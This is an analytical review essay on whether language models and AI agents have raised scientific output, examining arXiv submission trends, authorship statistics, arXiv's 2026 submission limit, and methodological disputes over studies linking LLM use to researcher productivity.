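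The timing fits less well in individual fields. Contaldi found that the single change in slope that best fit each field's data came in September 2024 for astrophysics, December 2024 for economics and May 2025 for statistics, all before the agents he has in mind. The statistics result matters most because the field's 26% excess is nearly as large as that of mathematics. If growth was already getting steeper in mid-2025, extending the average trend from 2022 would produce some of that excess even if nothing had changed that December.

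The ranking of fields also doesn't match their use of agents. In the one survey Contaldi found, economists and social scientists were the most likely to use a popular agentic coding tool in February 2026, and mathematicians the least. He infers that the effect depends on whether a tool can do a field's central task. That is plausible, but he proposed it after seeing the results. Agents still seem the best available explanation for mathematics, where the trend bends sharply in March 2026. They may explain only part of the rise in several other fields.

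### Does machine learning really show no break?

Contaldi writes in his abstract that the 2026 break is absent from the AI categories. This would be surprising, since machine learning researchers can use the same agents and write a lot of code. His figures support the weaker conclusion that any acceleration was small or hard to see.

The baseline for cs.AI is a problem because it assumes that the category keeps growing by 47% a year. At that rate it would double in under two years, and no field can grow that fast for long. Contaldi's excess measures only growth beyond this pace. Suppose the boom in AI research had been fading, and cs.AI would have grown by 25% in 2026 without agents. The actual growth of 42.7% would then mean about 14% more papers than without agents, but the model would still show no excess.

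The 21% deficit in cs.CL has a similar explanation. A trend with one bend fits the category best when the bend is in February 2024, and by 2025 its output was growing by only 21.0% a year. A single trend fitted across that slowdown was already too steep, so cs.CL would have fallen below it in 2026 whatever agents did.

Growth in cs.LG, the category closest to machine learning, rose from 20.0% to 25.3%, which gives about 4% more papers than unchanged growth would have. The search places the change in growth in June 2026, the last month tested, with a modest BIC drop of 8. The 5.5% excess over the trend is 2.6 times its standard error, but that error reflects only monthly scatter, not uncertainty about the trend itself. A small acceleration seems more likely than none, though the evidence is weak.

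arXiv's restriction on computer science review articles and position papers may also have hidden some of the increase. It dates from autumn 2025, shortly before the period in which Contaldi measures the excess, and his model doesn't adjust for it.

Contaldi also uses computer science as a comparison group and estimates that the excess was 11.6 percentage points larger in other fields. This is a fair description of the difference between the fields, but it would equal the effect of agents outside computer science only if agents had no effect inside it, and tools that write code have probably affected programmers.

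Even so, the arXiv figures make it unlikely that machine learning researchers doubled their output. Submissions to ICML doubled in the year to January 2026, while arXiv's machine learning category, cs.LG, grew by about a quarter over the following months. Submissions to AAAI had already doubled by August 2025, before the releases in question. Resubmitted papers and newcomers to these conferences probably explain much of the difference between conference and arXiv growth.

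Press accounts by The Insider and Avasthi (2026) report that the number of cs.AI papers grew more than sixfold in two years, whereas Contaldi's growth rates imply that it doubled. Contaldi counts every paper listed under cs.AI, including cross-listings. The higher figure may cover only papers with cs.AI as their main category. If so, part of the rise comes from authors choosing cs.AI for papers they would once have put under another main category. Gault (2026), writing for 404 Media, applies the sixfold increase to all of computer science. This is probably a mistake, since Contaldi's rates imply growth of about 65% for the field.

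### More mathematicians, or more papers from each?

The total number of papers can grow faster even if each researcher produces no more than before. Contaldi examined authorship in full only for mathematics. He retrieved the records of every mathematics paper from two months, a year apart, excluding those also listed under computer science.

| Mathematics | September 2025 | September 2026 | Ratio |
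|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 3,945 | 8,203 | 2.08 |
| Distinct authors | 8,267 | 13,536 | 1.64 |
| Papers per author, full counting | 1.11 | 1.27 | 1.14 |
| Authors per paper | 2.33 | 2.09 | 0.90 |
| Papers divided by distinct authors | 0.48 | 0.61 | 1.27 |

The last row, calculated from the first two, shows that average fractional output per active author rose by about 27%. The two rows above it give the same figure, because papers per author rose by 14% and the average paper had about 10% fewer authors to share the credit.

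Using logarithms, Contaldi attributes 67% of the growth to more distinct authors, 18% to more papers per author and 15% to smaller teams. He reads this as a broad increase across many authors, each submitting one or two papers. In a one-month window, existing authors who publish more often also show up as additional authors, so the 67% does not necessarily mean that mathematics mostly gained new people.

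The random-publication model used earlier for short windows gives a sense of how large this effect is. Authors' names appeared on title pages about 87% more often in September 2026 than a year before. There are two extreme ways to get that increase:

| Scenario | Growth in distinct authors | Papers per author in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Same people, each publishing 87% more often | 1.71 times | 1.21 |
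| 87% more people, each publishing as often as before | 1.87 times | 1.11 |
| Contaldi's data | 1.64 times | 1.27 |

The data are closer to the scenario with no new people at all. In that scenario, 74% of the growth in papers would still count as "more authors", which is more than the 67% that Contaldi found. His 67% is therefore no evidence that the number of mathematicians grew. (The model assumes that everyone publishes at the same average rate. Allowing rates to vary widely between people changes the predictions by only about 1%.)

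In a larger sample, more authors who share a name are mistaken for one person, so some of the rise to 1.27 is an error. To account for this, Contaldi drew random samples from September 2026 that matched September 2025 in size. The share of papers with an author who appeared on at least three papers that month rose from 7.8% to 23.5% in the full data, but only to 10.8% in the matched samples. The number of authors with more than five papers rose from 3 to 53 in the full data, but only to 8 in the matched samples.

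However, matching removes real growth along with the error. Randomly dropping half of the papers also halves each person's expected count, so if every mathematician had doubled their output, the matched sample would look just like the previous year's. The small remaining difference therefore doesn't show that output per mathematician barely changed, though it does support Contaldi's narrower point that a few extremely prolific people don't account for the surge.

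Output per mathematician could have risen by much less than 27% or doubled, depending on how many authors were new. Some probably were, since RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?* reports that people outside academia now use AI to write mathematics papers, including correct solutions to known problems. Separating the effect of new authors from a rise in output per mathematician would require tracking a fixed group of mathematicians.

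Contaldi's data also include no measure of quality, and he leaves open whether the extra papers contain a matching number of established results. He doesn't provide an author breakdown for machine learning. The 27% figure describes mathematics in a single month, and it would be a mistake to apply it to a field where the total grew much less.

### The shift to solo papers

Until 2025, teams were growing, and larger teams explained most of the rise in papers per author that Brand found across arXiv. Teams are now shrinking in some fields. Contaldi tracked the share of single-author papers, using samples of 1,000 papers a month for mathematics and condensed matter physics and every paper for two smaller fields.

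| Field | Solo share, Jan 2022–Nov 2025 | Solo share, Sep 2026 | Growth in solo papers, 2026 | Growth in multi-author papers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 28.8% | 37.7% | +70% | +33% |
| Condensed matter physics | 7.6% | 11.8% | +71% | +13% |
| Quantitative biology | 11.7% | 16.9% | +44% | −9% |
| Experimental particle physics | 23.6% | 19.9% | +28% | +6% |

The growth figures again compare January to September with the same months of the previous year. Solo papers in mathematics had grown by only 8% in 2025, and those in condensed matter hadn't grown at all. Solo papers made up 28.5% of mathematics output in 2025 but accounted for 46% of its increase in 2026. In quantitative biology, solo papers rose even though the field's total fell by 3.4%, so a count of all papers would not have shown this rise.

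Experimental particle physics is again the control, since its papers usually report measurements by large collaborations, and the result is again mixed. Its solo share shows no break in 2025 or 2026 and ended lower than it began. But its solo papers grew much faster than its multi-author papers in 2026, as in the other fields. Contaldi points to the two-year change, in which solo papers grew by 13% and multi-author papers by 30%. The field posts only about 200 papers a month, fewer than 50 of them solo, so large yearly swings are unsurprising and the result isn't strong evidence in either direction.

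The timing in mathematics also doesn't quite fit AI agents as the explanation. The best estimate for when solo authorship changed is September 2025, with a plausible range from July to November. Most of that range is before the releases of late 2025, and September is about six months before the jump in submissions. Condensed matter fits better, with both changes around the end of 2025.

One reading is that agents now do work that a coauthor used to do. Contaldi's own single-author preprint shows how this could happen. He went from his first question to a complete draft in about 3.75 hours, exchanging some 60 messages with the agent, which made 176 tool calls. He estimates that the same analysis would otherwise have taken at least a working week, though nobody timed the alternative. Another reading is that more people without colleagues in the field have started to post papers. Contaldi can't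 distinguish between these because arXiv's records don't include an author's career stage. He worries that established researchers may be finishing projects they would once have given to students.

The shift also reverses the bias of full counting, which exaggerated the rise in output per researcher while teams were growing and now understates it. In mathematics, output per active author rose by 14% under full counting and 27% under fractional counting. Comparable figures for machine learning in 2026 would need the cs.LG author lists, which Contaldi didn't analyse.

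### arXiv's limit on submissions

On 1 October 2026, arXiv began limiting each submitter to two new papers per calendar month. Boboris (2026) announced the rule for arXiv in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calling it a "stopgap" while the organisation works out what to expect of authors who use advanced AI. She explains that before AI, there was a practical limit to how many papers a person could write, and volunteer moderators only had to restrain the few who far exceeded it. September's record total produced almost 9,000 support tickets.

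Boboris writes that open repositories in general are seeing a sharp increase in submissions per author per month. The announcement supports this only with total submissions: 9,869 in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. RMF24 gives a total of 26,646 for September 2025. Year-on-year growth for September therefore rose from about 30% in 2025 to 51% in 2026, but these totals don't show how many people were submitting.

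arXiv's other complaint is about quality. Gault quotes it as seeing more thin papers, more cases where authors split one study into several articles, and more dense papers written by AI. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, blames a relatively small proportion of authors for sending in many poor papers and using up the moderators' time. Contaldi found that prolific authors account for only a minority of the growth in mathematics. The two claims are compatible, since his data cover papers that arXiv posted, while moderators must also read the ones they reject.

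A paper counts only towards the uploader's allowance, even if it is rejected, according to The Insider. The astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around the limit by having different coauthors upload papers. Solo authors can't do this, so the rule most restricts solo papers, whose number had been growing fastest. Some solo authors may add a coauthor who can submit for them. A fall in the solo share after September 2026 could therefore reflect the rule, even if people were working alone as much as before.

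The limit should matter less for the overall total. Contaldi reasons that it can affect a paper only if one of its authors appears on at least three papers that month, which was true of 23.5% of mathematics papers in September 2026. Early figures show no drop. By 23 October, arXiv had received 31,672 submissions for the month, already 14% more than in all of October 2025. At that pace, the October total would be about 41,000. Contaldi plans to report the full count in a revised version, but neither that version nor a formal reply to the study appears to be public yet.

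Avasthi objects that the amount of science entering the record now depends on moderators' time rather than on how much science people are doing. The totals so far don't support this. But if AI lets individuals write many more papers, the cap will become a problem for measuring output per researcher with arXiv, because the most productive people will reach it first and their further gains won't appear in the data.

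## Do researchers who use language models publish more than they would have?

Monthly totals don't show which papers involved AI, so several groups of researchers have tried to identify which authors use language models and compare their output with that of similar non-users. The non-users are stand-ins, because nobody can observe how much the users would have published without the tool.

The best-known estimate comes from Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues' *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (*Science*, December 2025). They found that authors who began using language models later posted 36.2% more preprints on arXiv, relative to similar non-users. The gain was 52.9% on bioRxiv, a preprint server for biology, and 59.8% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities. Probably half or more of the arXiv gain comes from the method used to date adoption,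 and nobody has established how much of the rest AI caused.

### Detectors, event studies and placebo tests

Kusumegi and colleagues built a detector to find researchers who use language models. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared how often each word appeared in the two versions. The detector uses these frequencies to give every later abstract a score, α, between 0 and 1, which estimates how much of the text resembles the rewritten versions. An abstract that scores above a chosen threshold, such as 0.1, counts as LLM-assisted. The detector works only on abstracts and can't identify which coauthor used the model. Kusumegi and colleagues also think it almost certainly misses people who edit the model's text heavily.

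An event study lines authors up by the month in which each of them adopted the tool, whatever the calendar date. In words, the model is:

log of an author's expected papers = author's usual level + calendar-month effect + γₖ

Here k is the number of months since adoption, and only adopters have a γ. The month before adoption (k = −1) is the reference, with γ set to zero, so every other γ is a gain or loss relative to that month. Non-adopters help estimate the calendar-month effects, so that a month when everyone publishes more doesn't look like a gain for adopters.

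The γ values are in log points, which convert to per cent as 100 × (e^γ − 1). The two units are close for small values, where 0.05 log points is 5.1%, but differ more for larger ones, where 0.36 log points is 43%. The 36.2% gain on arXiv is 0.309 log points.

A placebo test repeats the analysis on data the tool can't have affected, such as data from before ChatGPT existed. If a gain still appears, the method is producing it.

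### Whom the *Science* study covers

Kusumegi and colleagues used 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024. They counted an author as an adopter from the month of that author's first flagged abstract onward.

The study provides little evidence about machine learning, because Kusumegi and colleagues excluded the core AI categories (cs.LG, cs.AI, cs.CL, computer vision and information retrieval) so that the boom in AI research wouldn't look like a gain from using AI. The 36.2% figure therefore describes physicists, mathematicians, other computer scientists and the rest of arXiv. It is also dated, because the data end in mid-2024, before reasoning models and well before the AI agents of late 2025.

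Kusumegi and colleagues used names and institutions to guess which authors find it harder to write in English, and these authors had larger gains. On arXiv, authors with Asian names at Asian institutions gained 43.0%, while authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries gained 23.7%. On SSRN, the same two groups gained 88.9% and 46.2%. A writing tool should be most useful to people who find writing hard, so this pattern suggests a real effect, but the dating problem can also produce it.

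### How the dating rule creates a false gain

Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet objected in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (May 2026) that dating adoption by a researcher's first flagged abstract would produce an apparent gain in output even if language models had no effect.

Suppose the detector flags each paper with probability p, independently of the others. An author with n papers in a month then has a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of at least one flag. If p is 0.147, the chance is 14.7% with one paper, 27.2% with two and 47.1% with four. Authors therefore tend to be counted as adopters in a month when they happen to post a lot.

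The larger problem is that the event study measures everything against the month before, which by definition contains no flagged paper. Months without flagged papers have fewer papers on average.

Output can seem to rise after an author's first flagged paper even if nobody writes more. Suppose 1,000 authors each write one paper a month on average, at random times, and their habits never change. In an average month they write 1,000 papers, of which the detector flags 147. In the month before their own first flag, authors by definition have no flagged papers, so the group averages only the 853 unflagged ones. After the first flag, both kinds count and the average returns to 1,000, an apparent rise of 17.2% (1,000/853 = 1.172).

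More generally, if an author averages μ papers a month, the reference month averages μ(1 − p) and later months average μ. The false gain in log points is:

ln μ − ln(μ(1 − p)) = −ln(1 − p)

The author's rate μ cancels out, so prolific and occasional authors show the same false gain. For p = 0.147, the gain is 0.159 log points, or 17.2% again. This simple form holds only if papers arrive at random at a steady rate. If an author's papers come in bursts, the false gain is larger.

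Renault and colleagues simulated 100,000 such authors 1,000 times. When they dated adoption by first detection, a standard test showed a significant gain in 99.8% of cases. When they assigned the dates at random, the figure was 4.9%, about the rate expected by chance. The original chart left out the month of adoption. When they ran the published code with it restored, output jumped sharply in that month, as expected from the argument.

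Even a perfect detector wouldn't remove the problem. If an author started using ChatGPT in March but posted nothing until June, the study would date the adoption to June and use May, when the author posted no papers, as the baseline.

### What the placebo tests found

Renault and colleagues then rebuilt the study from arXiv's public records, with their own version of the detector. The average gain over the 17 months after adoption was 0.36 log points, close to the published result. They kept the dating rule and replaced the detector with flags that carry no information about AI use:

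- With flags for abstracts that contain an ordinary word, the gain was 0.40 for "data", 0.39 for "paper" and 0.31 for "find", or 0.37 on average.
- With flags assigned to papers at random, it was 0.30 on average.
- With the real detector applied to January 2020 to June 2022, before ChatGPT, it was 0.11. All of those flags must be false alarms.

The first result seems devastating, because the word "data" does as well as a detector of AI writing. But the size of the false gain depends on how often a flag occurs, and these are common words, which probably turn up in far more abstracts than the detector flags. The random flags make the dependence visible:

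| Share of papers flagged | False gain by the formula (log points) | In per cent | Gain with random flags on arXiv data (log points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.105 | 11.1% | 0.16 |
| 14.7% | 0.159 | 17.2% | – |
| 20% | 0.223 | 25.0% | 0.31 |
| 30% | 0.357 | 42.9% | 0.44 |

The gains on real data are larger than the formula gives, perhaps because real authors publish in bursts. The detector's flag rate in the original study was 14.7%. Interpolating between the rows gives about 0.23 log points for random flags at that rate, which leaves 0.13 of the measured 0.36. So if the rebuilt detector had a similar flag rate, Renault and colleagues' figures suggest that the dating rule produced nearly two-thirds of the measured gain and something else produced the rest. They argue only that the event study would have shown a gain whether or not language models raised output, so its result isn't distinctive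 evidence of a real increase.

The dating rule could also explain the difference between language groups. If the detector flags papers at a higher rate p when their authors find English hard, −ln(1 − p) is larger for those authors. Flag rates of 22% for one group and 10% for the other would produce the whole gap between 43.0% and 23.7% on arXiv, even if the tool helped both groups equally.

### The reply and its alternative designs

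Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) replied in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, dated 3 August 2026. They accept that the error is real but argue that it is too small to explain their result. They also object that the placebo would capture part of any true gain, because if AI users did publish more after 2022, any flag that depends on output would tend to pick out the same people. In their data, real adopters were about 1.3 to 1.5 times as common among the placebo's "adopters" as expected by chance.

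Their main evidence comes from three designs:

| Design | Gain | What it removes | What it leaves, besides self-selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector compared with random flags at the same rate | 0.119 log points (12.6%) | The false gain at the detector's average flag rate | Differences between authors in how often they get flags |
| Output in early 2024 compared with early 2022, for authors flagged in 2023 | 17.3% to 25.1% | The quiet reference month | Any general change between 2022 and 2024 |
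| Adopters compared with authors not yet flagged | 0.068 log points (7.0%) | The quiet reference month, by giving both groups one | Differences between authors in how often they get flags |

In the first row, Kusumegi and colleagues assigned flags at random, at the detector's rate of 14.7%, and measured how much larger the result was with the detector's flags. The excess was 0.119 (95% confidence interval 0.068 to 0.169). With a stricter threshold of 0.5, the detector flags 5.4% of papers and the excess is 0.183. This increase is consistent with a real effect, which should be clearer among the most obvious users, though the two confidence intervals overlap.

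The before-and-after comparison identifies adopters by their 2023 papers and measures output in the first halves of 2022 and 2024. It uses no months near the first flag, so the dating error can't affect it. The estimate is 17.3% with the looser threshold and 25.1% with the stricter one, so the range between them is not a confidence interval.

But this design has no comparison group for the same years, so it also captures anything else that raised output between 2022 and 2024. One candidate is team growth, which Brand says explains most of the rise in output per arXiv author since late 2022. Kusumegi and colleagues count whole papers, so growing teams could account for some of the 17.3%. They ran the same comparison on data from before ChatGPT and found changes of −0.9% and 0.0%, which shows that the design doesn't automatically produce gains. But those data cover 2020 to 2022, when the pandemic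 first raised and then lowered arXiv's totals, and they don't show what the trend would have been afterwards.

The third design matches each new adopter with authors who posted the same number of papers that month but had not yet had a flagged paper. Neither group can have a flagged paper in the reference month, so both groups' output is lower than usual that month, and comparing them should cancel the error. If language models raise output, controls who adopt later will benefit too, which shrinks the estimate. Kusumegi and colleagues therefore call 0.068 a lower bound on the association.

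That may be too confident. The correction is exact only if adopters and controls have the same flag rate, and they probably don't. Some people use a language model for most of their papers and others for none. Heavy users are more likely to be among the adopters. Because the detector flags more of their papers, a month without flags is one in which they had unusually few papers. A flag rate of 16% among adopters and 10% among controls would by itself produce a gap of 0.069 log points, as large as the whole estimate. The comparison with random flags has the same weakness, because random flags are assigned to everyone's papers at the same rate. The null results from before ChatGPT can't rule this out, because authors could not yet differ in how much they used it.

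Kusumegi and colleagues report two further checks. In one, they dropped adoption dates and tested whether authors published more in the quarter after their papers scored higher on the detector. They did, with a coefficient of 0.103 for the average score. The placebo coefficient was −0.086, which wasn't statistically significant but is almost as far from zero as the real one, so the check is less convincing than it would be if the placebo coefficient were zero.

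In the other, they flagged only the 0.2% of papers with the highest scores, then repeated the estimate with the lowest 0.2% flagged instead. The estimated gains differed by 15.3%. With so few papers flagged, the formula gives a false gain of only 0.2%, so the dating rule is very unlikely to explain that difference unless the flags are heavily concentrated among a few authors. This is probably the best evidence that the association isn't purely mechanical.

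The comment has since appeared in *PNAS*, according to RITM, Renault's economics research centre at Université Paris-Saclay. No separate answer to the reply appears to be public.

### Who chooses to use a language model

None of these designs deals with self-selection. Authors decide whether and when to use a language model, and their reasons may also affect how much they publish. A researcher with three nearly finished manuscripts has more use for a drafting tool than one who has just started a long experiment. A postdoctoral researcher about to apply for jobs might try ChatGPT and also work longer hours. In each case, output would rise after adoption even if the tool had no effect.

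An event study can reveal selection bias if adopters' output was already growing faster than non-adopters' before they adopted. It can't if researchers adopt just as their output rises for other reasons. Placebo tests on earlier years don't help either, because nobody could choose to use ChatGPT in 2020.

Selection could instead make the benefit look too small, because people who have fallen behind may be the keenest to try a tool they expect to save time. Users whom the detector misses would also lower the estimate, because they end up in the comparison group. Positive selection seems more likely, since a writing tool is of little use to someone without a paper to write, but the available data can't settle the question. Kusumegi and colleagues make no causal claim in either paper, and in the reply they say they are defending the existence and direction of an association, not its size.

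arXiv's totals offer a rough check on the size. Suppose that by mid-2024 a third of authors used language models and wrote a third of the papers. If each gained 36.2%, the total would be about 12% higher than otherwise, within a year and a half of ChatGPT's release. Contaldi found that papers outside computer science kept growing at about their historical rate until late 2025, and an addition of that size would have been hard to miss. With gains of 7.0% to 12.6%, the total would be only 2% to 4% higher, which would disappear in the normal variation from year to year. The one-third is a guess, and individual counts can rise faster than totals if people merely join each other's papers. Still, the totals fit the reply's smaller estimates better than the original one.

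### Social and behavioural scientists

In *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance*, Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch (2025) studied researchers in economics, psychology and the other social sciences without relying on adoption dates. They started with 65 words that earlier work had linked to AI writing, such as "delve", and kept the 12 whose frequency at least tripled between 2021 and 2025. They classified a researcher as a user if these words made up a larger share of the person's titles and abstracts in 2023–2025 than in 2019–2022. They then paired each user with a non-user who had a similar publication record, career age, field and language background. This gave them 107,418 researchers, half of them users.

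The study counted peer-reviewed journal articles, so it complements the preprint data. In an article for the website ProMarket about an earlier version, Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch put the users' gain at about 15% in 2023 and 36% in 2024. Users also published in journals with higher impact factors, by 1.3% and 2.0%. A revision dated October 2026 raises the output gains to 19% and 42% and adds 72% for 2025. Because the average researcher in the sample published 0.64 articles in 2022, the 72% gain amounts to roughly half an extra article a year.

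This classification doesn't use an adoption month, so there is no quiet month before adoption. But it still depends on how much a person publishes after 2022, because an author with more abstracts has more chances to use one of the twelve words. Filimonovic and colleagues acknowledge that this may raise their estimate, and that other author-level studies share the problem, including one by Hao and colleagues on AI as a research method.

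This bias could be large. Suppose AI has no effect and every researcher averages 0.64 articles a year. Suppose also that no abstract before 2023 contains a marker word and each later one has a 30% chance of containing one. Among people with at least one article in 2023–2025, those with a marker word would average 2.66 articles over the three years and those without would average 1.82, so the people classed as users would appear to publish 46% more. If the chance of a marker word rose from 10% in 2023 to 50% in 2025 as these words spread, the false gain would rise from slightly below zero to 143% over the same period. The steady rise from 19% to 72% is therefore weaker evidence of an AI effect than it looks.

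This toy case is cruder than the real procedure, which compares shares of words and controls for the number of coauthors. Filimonovic and colleagues tried many other definitions of a user, and the 2025 gain stayed between about 52% and 88%. The lowest figure comes from classifying people by their single-author papers alone, which removes doubt about which coauthor used the tool. All these definitions still use text from the years in which the study measures output, so they can't remove the link between a researcher's output and being classified as a user.

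The journal results don't settle the question either. In the revision, users' average journal rank was about 1% higher in 2024 and 2025, but this improvement disappeared when users were identified from single-author papers. The number of articles they published in the top 5% of journals rose by 81% in 2025, compared with 71% for other journals. If AI were mainly helping people publish weak papers, one would expect the average rank to fall. But the average would also stay about the same if the classification simply picked out people who happened to publish more.

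The 2025 gain was 97% in countries whose languages are distant from English and 57% in English-speaking countries. It was 82% for researchers in their first seven years of publishing and 64% for others. It was 97% in subfields that rely heavily on coding and 62% in those that rely on writing. The coding result is perhaps the most relevant to machine learning, but it comes from only 2,122 people, and they are social scientists.

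### Biomedical authors

In *AI-Assisted Writing is Growing Fastest among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) found a much weaker association in biomedicine. They estimated the fraction of sentences that a language model had written in the introductions and discussions of about two million papers. For authors who published in both 2021–2022 and 2023–2024, they compared the change in that fraction with the change in each author's number of papers.

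The coefficients were 2.456 for first authors and 3.334 for corresponding authors, who usually oversee the project. These describe a move from no AI sentences to only AI sentences, so an increase of ten percentage points goes with about a quarter of a paper more over two years for first authors and a third of a paper for corresponding authors. Average output fell slightly over the period, perhaps because the pandemic had temporarily raised it, so heavier users differed mostly in that their output fell less or grew a little. Liu and colleagues call the association modest and don't claim that it is causal.

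Even this may be too high. Liu and colleagues measured each author's AI use in each period by the paper with the highest AI fraction, because many people had few papers. A maximum tends to rise with the number of items. For example, one roll of a die averages 3.5, but the higher of two rolls averages about 4.5. An author who published more in 2023–2024 for any reason would therefore tend to appear to have increased their AI use.

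Three research groups measured AI use in three different ways, but under each measure, people who publish more are more likely to be counted as users. Because the methods share this flaw, their agreement on a positive association is weaker evidence than it would be if their flaws were unrelated. The before-and-after comparison in Kusumegi and colleagues' reply partly avoids the problem because it measures output in years other than the one used to identify users.

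### Machine learning researchers and causal evidence

No public estimate appears to exist of how much more machine learning researchers publish because they use language models. The closest study is Kwon and Yang (2025), which covered more than 218,000 computer science papers and found that output rose after ChatGPT's release, according to *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026). That rise alone is not evidence that ChatGPT increased output, because the field was already growing quickly. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* acknowledges the same limitation in its own analysis of originality, because every researcher gained access to ChatGPT at once and nobody observed who used it.

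Estimates from other fields could be too low or too high for machine learning. Machine learning researchers write a lot of code, which language models help with, and the 2024 data largely predate capable coding agents, so the effect could be larger than those estimates suggest. But it could also be smaller, because writing papers faster doesn't speed up experiments that are waiting for computing time. Many machine learning researchers also adopted language models early, so it would be hard to find non-users who are otherwise similar to users.

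Causal evidence on papers is missing for other fields too. It could come from an experiment that gives some scientists access to language models at random, or from an event that changes their access for reasons unrelated to their work. One such event occurred in 2023, when Italy's data protection authority had ChatGPT blocked for about a month. *Beyond Code* (2025) describes a study of how the ban affected Italian users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Losing access made no significant overall difference to the quantity or quality of their output, although they closed fewer issues (entries for bugs and tasks). Less experienced users seemed to do better without ChatGPT.

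The result concerns code over a short period, and papers can take many months to write, so it doesn't contradict a gain in papers. Studying a longer ban might not help much either. Filimonovic and colleagues cite work by Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy that found official restrictions on ChatGPT did little to stop scientists from using it.

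## How can AI drafting raise paper counts without adding findings?

If language models help researchers publish more, whether knowledge also grows depends on how the researchers use the time they save on writing. They might do more research, which would add to knowledge. They might also split the research they were already doing into more papers, or write up small ideas that previously weren't worth the effort.

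### A worked case

A hypothetical researcher works 1,800 hours a year. Each of her papers takes 200 hours of research and 100 hours of writing, so she finishes six a year and spends 1,200 hours on research. A language model then cuts the writing to 30 hours per paper.

If she spends the saved time on research and keeps her papers as substantial as before, each one takes 230 hours and she finishes about 7.8 a year. If she keeps her research at 1,200 hours and still spends 600 hours writing, she can produce 20 papers from the same amount of research.

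She could also keep her six main papers, which now take 1,380 hours, and use the other 420 hours to produce six extra papers on minor ideas, each needing 40 hours of research and 30 of writing.

| What she does with the saved time | Papers per year | Hours of research | Research hours per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the language model | 6 | 1,200 | 200 |
| More research | 7.8 | 1,565 (+30%) | 200 |
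| Splits the same research | 20 | 1,200 | 60 |
| Writes up minor ideas as well | 12 | 1,440 (+20%) | 120 |

The research behind the minor papers is probably worth less per hour, since she passed over those ideas when each took 100 hours to write up. It still has some value, because researchers often don't write up failed experiments, and a short paper about one can save someone else from repeating it.

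The paper count alone can't show which of these happened. A researcher could also reach 7.8 papers, the smallest increase in the table, by splitting 1,200 hours of research into slightly smaller papers and spending the remaining 365 hours on teaching.

The size of an increase is a partial clue to its cause. If AI saves only writing time and papers stay as substantial as before, this researcher could go from six papers to at most nine, a rise of 50%, even if writing took no time. In general, with r hours of research and w hours of writing per paper, the largest possible rise is w/r. Anything beyond that has to come from thinner papers or longer working hours. The 36.2% gain that Kusumegi and colleagues first reported for arXiv is below this ceiling, but to reach it she would have to cut her writing from 100 hours per paper to about 20. For the 7.0% to 12.6% in their later reply, she would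 only have to cut it to between 80 and 66 hours, which seems more believable for the chatbots of 2023 and 2024.

The ceiling depends on the assumption that writing takes a third of her time. It also stops being useful once AI agents run experiments, because r then falls as well.

There is little direct evidence on whether AI drafting leads researchers to split one study into several papers, and there appears to be no public estimate of how often this happens. When ICLR reported possible near-duplicates among its 2026 submissions, it suggested that language models make this kind of copying easier, though authors also do it without them.

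### How much of the text is AI-assisted?

The best-known early estimate is by Liang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*. They compared word frequencies much as Kusumegi and colleagues did, but looked for the mixture of human and AI writing that best matched each month's papers as a whole. This estimates the share of sentences that a model substantially changed, beyond correcting spelling and grammar. In computer science abstracts, the share rose from 2.4% in November 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, to 22.5% by September 2024. The earlier figure is about what the method reports for text with no AI in it. In mathematics, the share had reached only 7.7% by September 2024.

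First authors who posted more preprints used somewhat more AI in their abstracts. Liang and colleagues estimate that by September 2024, language models had changed 22.9% of sentences in abstracts by first authors with at least three computer science preprints in 2023, compared with 20.0% for those with two or fewer. The pattern also holds within machine learning, computer vision and language research. Because the measure is an average over sentences, authors can't raise it just by posting more papers, as they could in studies that classify authors as AI users. But the gap is small, and it may only mean that people in a hurry post more and also rely more on ChatGPT. Liang and colleagues did not check whether the preprints were later published.

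Liang and colleagues also found more AI text in shorter papers and in papers whose abstracts closely resembled another abstract (23.0%, against 18.7% for the rest). Splitting one study into several papers would produce this pattern, since the pieces would be short and similar. However, a crowded research area would also produce similar papers, and a language model can make unrelated abstracts look alike by reusing the same phrasing. They think their data lean towards the models causing the similarity.

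The newest figures for machine learning come from NeurIPS (2026). The conference's organisers ran Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, on 996 submissions to the datasets and evaluations track from each of 2025 and 2026. Pangram flagged at least half of the text in 5.6% of the 2025 papers and 43.7% of the 2026 papers. One track may not represent the whole field, but the share rose nearly eightfold in a year.

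The rates on arXiv are lower, and the data are slightly older. In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, Elazar and Antoniak (2026) also used Pangram, mostly on titles and abstracts. It flagged 2.7% of non-review computer science papers in 2023 and 23.3% in 2025. The 2025 figure fell to 16% when they ran Pangram on full texts, presumably because some authors had used a model mainly for the abstract. Their rate for the machine learning category is 9.9%, but this pools several years, which understates recent use.

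Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *MELD*, built a detector and applied it to sections of arXiv papers from all fields. They flagged a section if it scored higher than 99% of comparable text from 2016–2022. This flagged 4.1% of sections in 2023 and 25.4% in January to July 2026. The detector also estimated that most flagged sections had been polished or paraphrased by a language model, and that fewer than 2% had been written by one from scratch. Scores levelled off or fell in some AI-related fields in 2026, possibly because newer models write differently, so flat scores in machine learning would not necessarily mean that use had stopped growing.

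Mathematics, where Contaldi found the largest excess of papers in 2026, has quickly caught up with other fields in AI drafting. *SnapJudge* (Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra, 2026) flagged 23.1% of prose passages and 17.6% of proofs in mathematics papers from August 2026, both up from close to zero before 2023.

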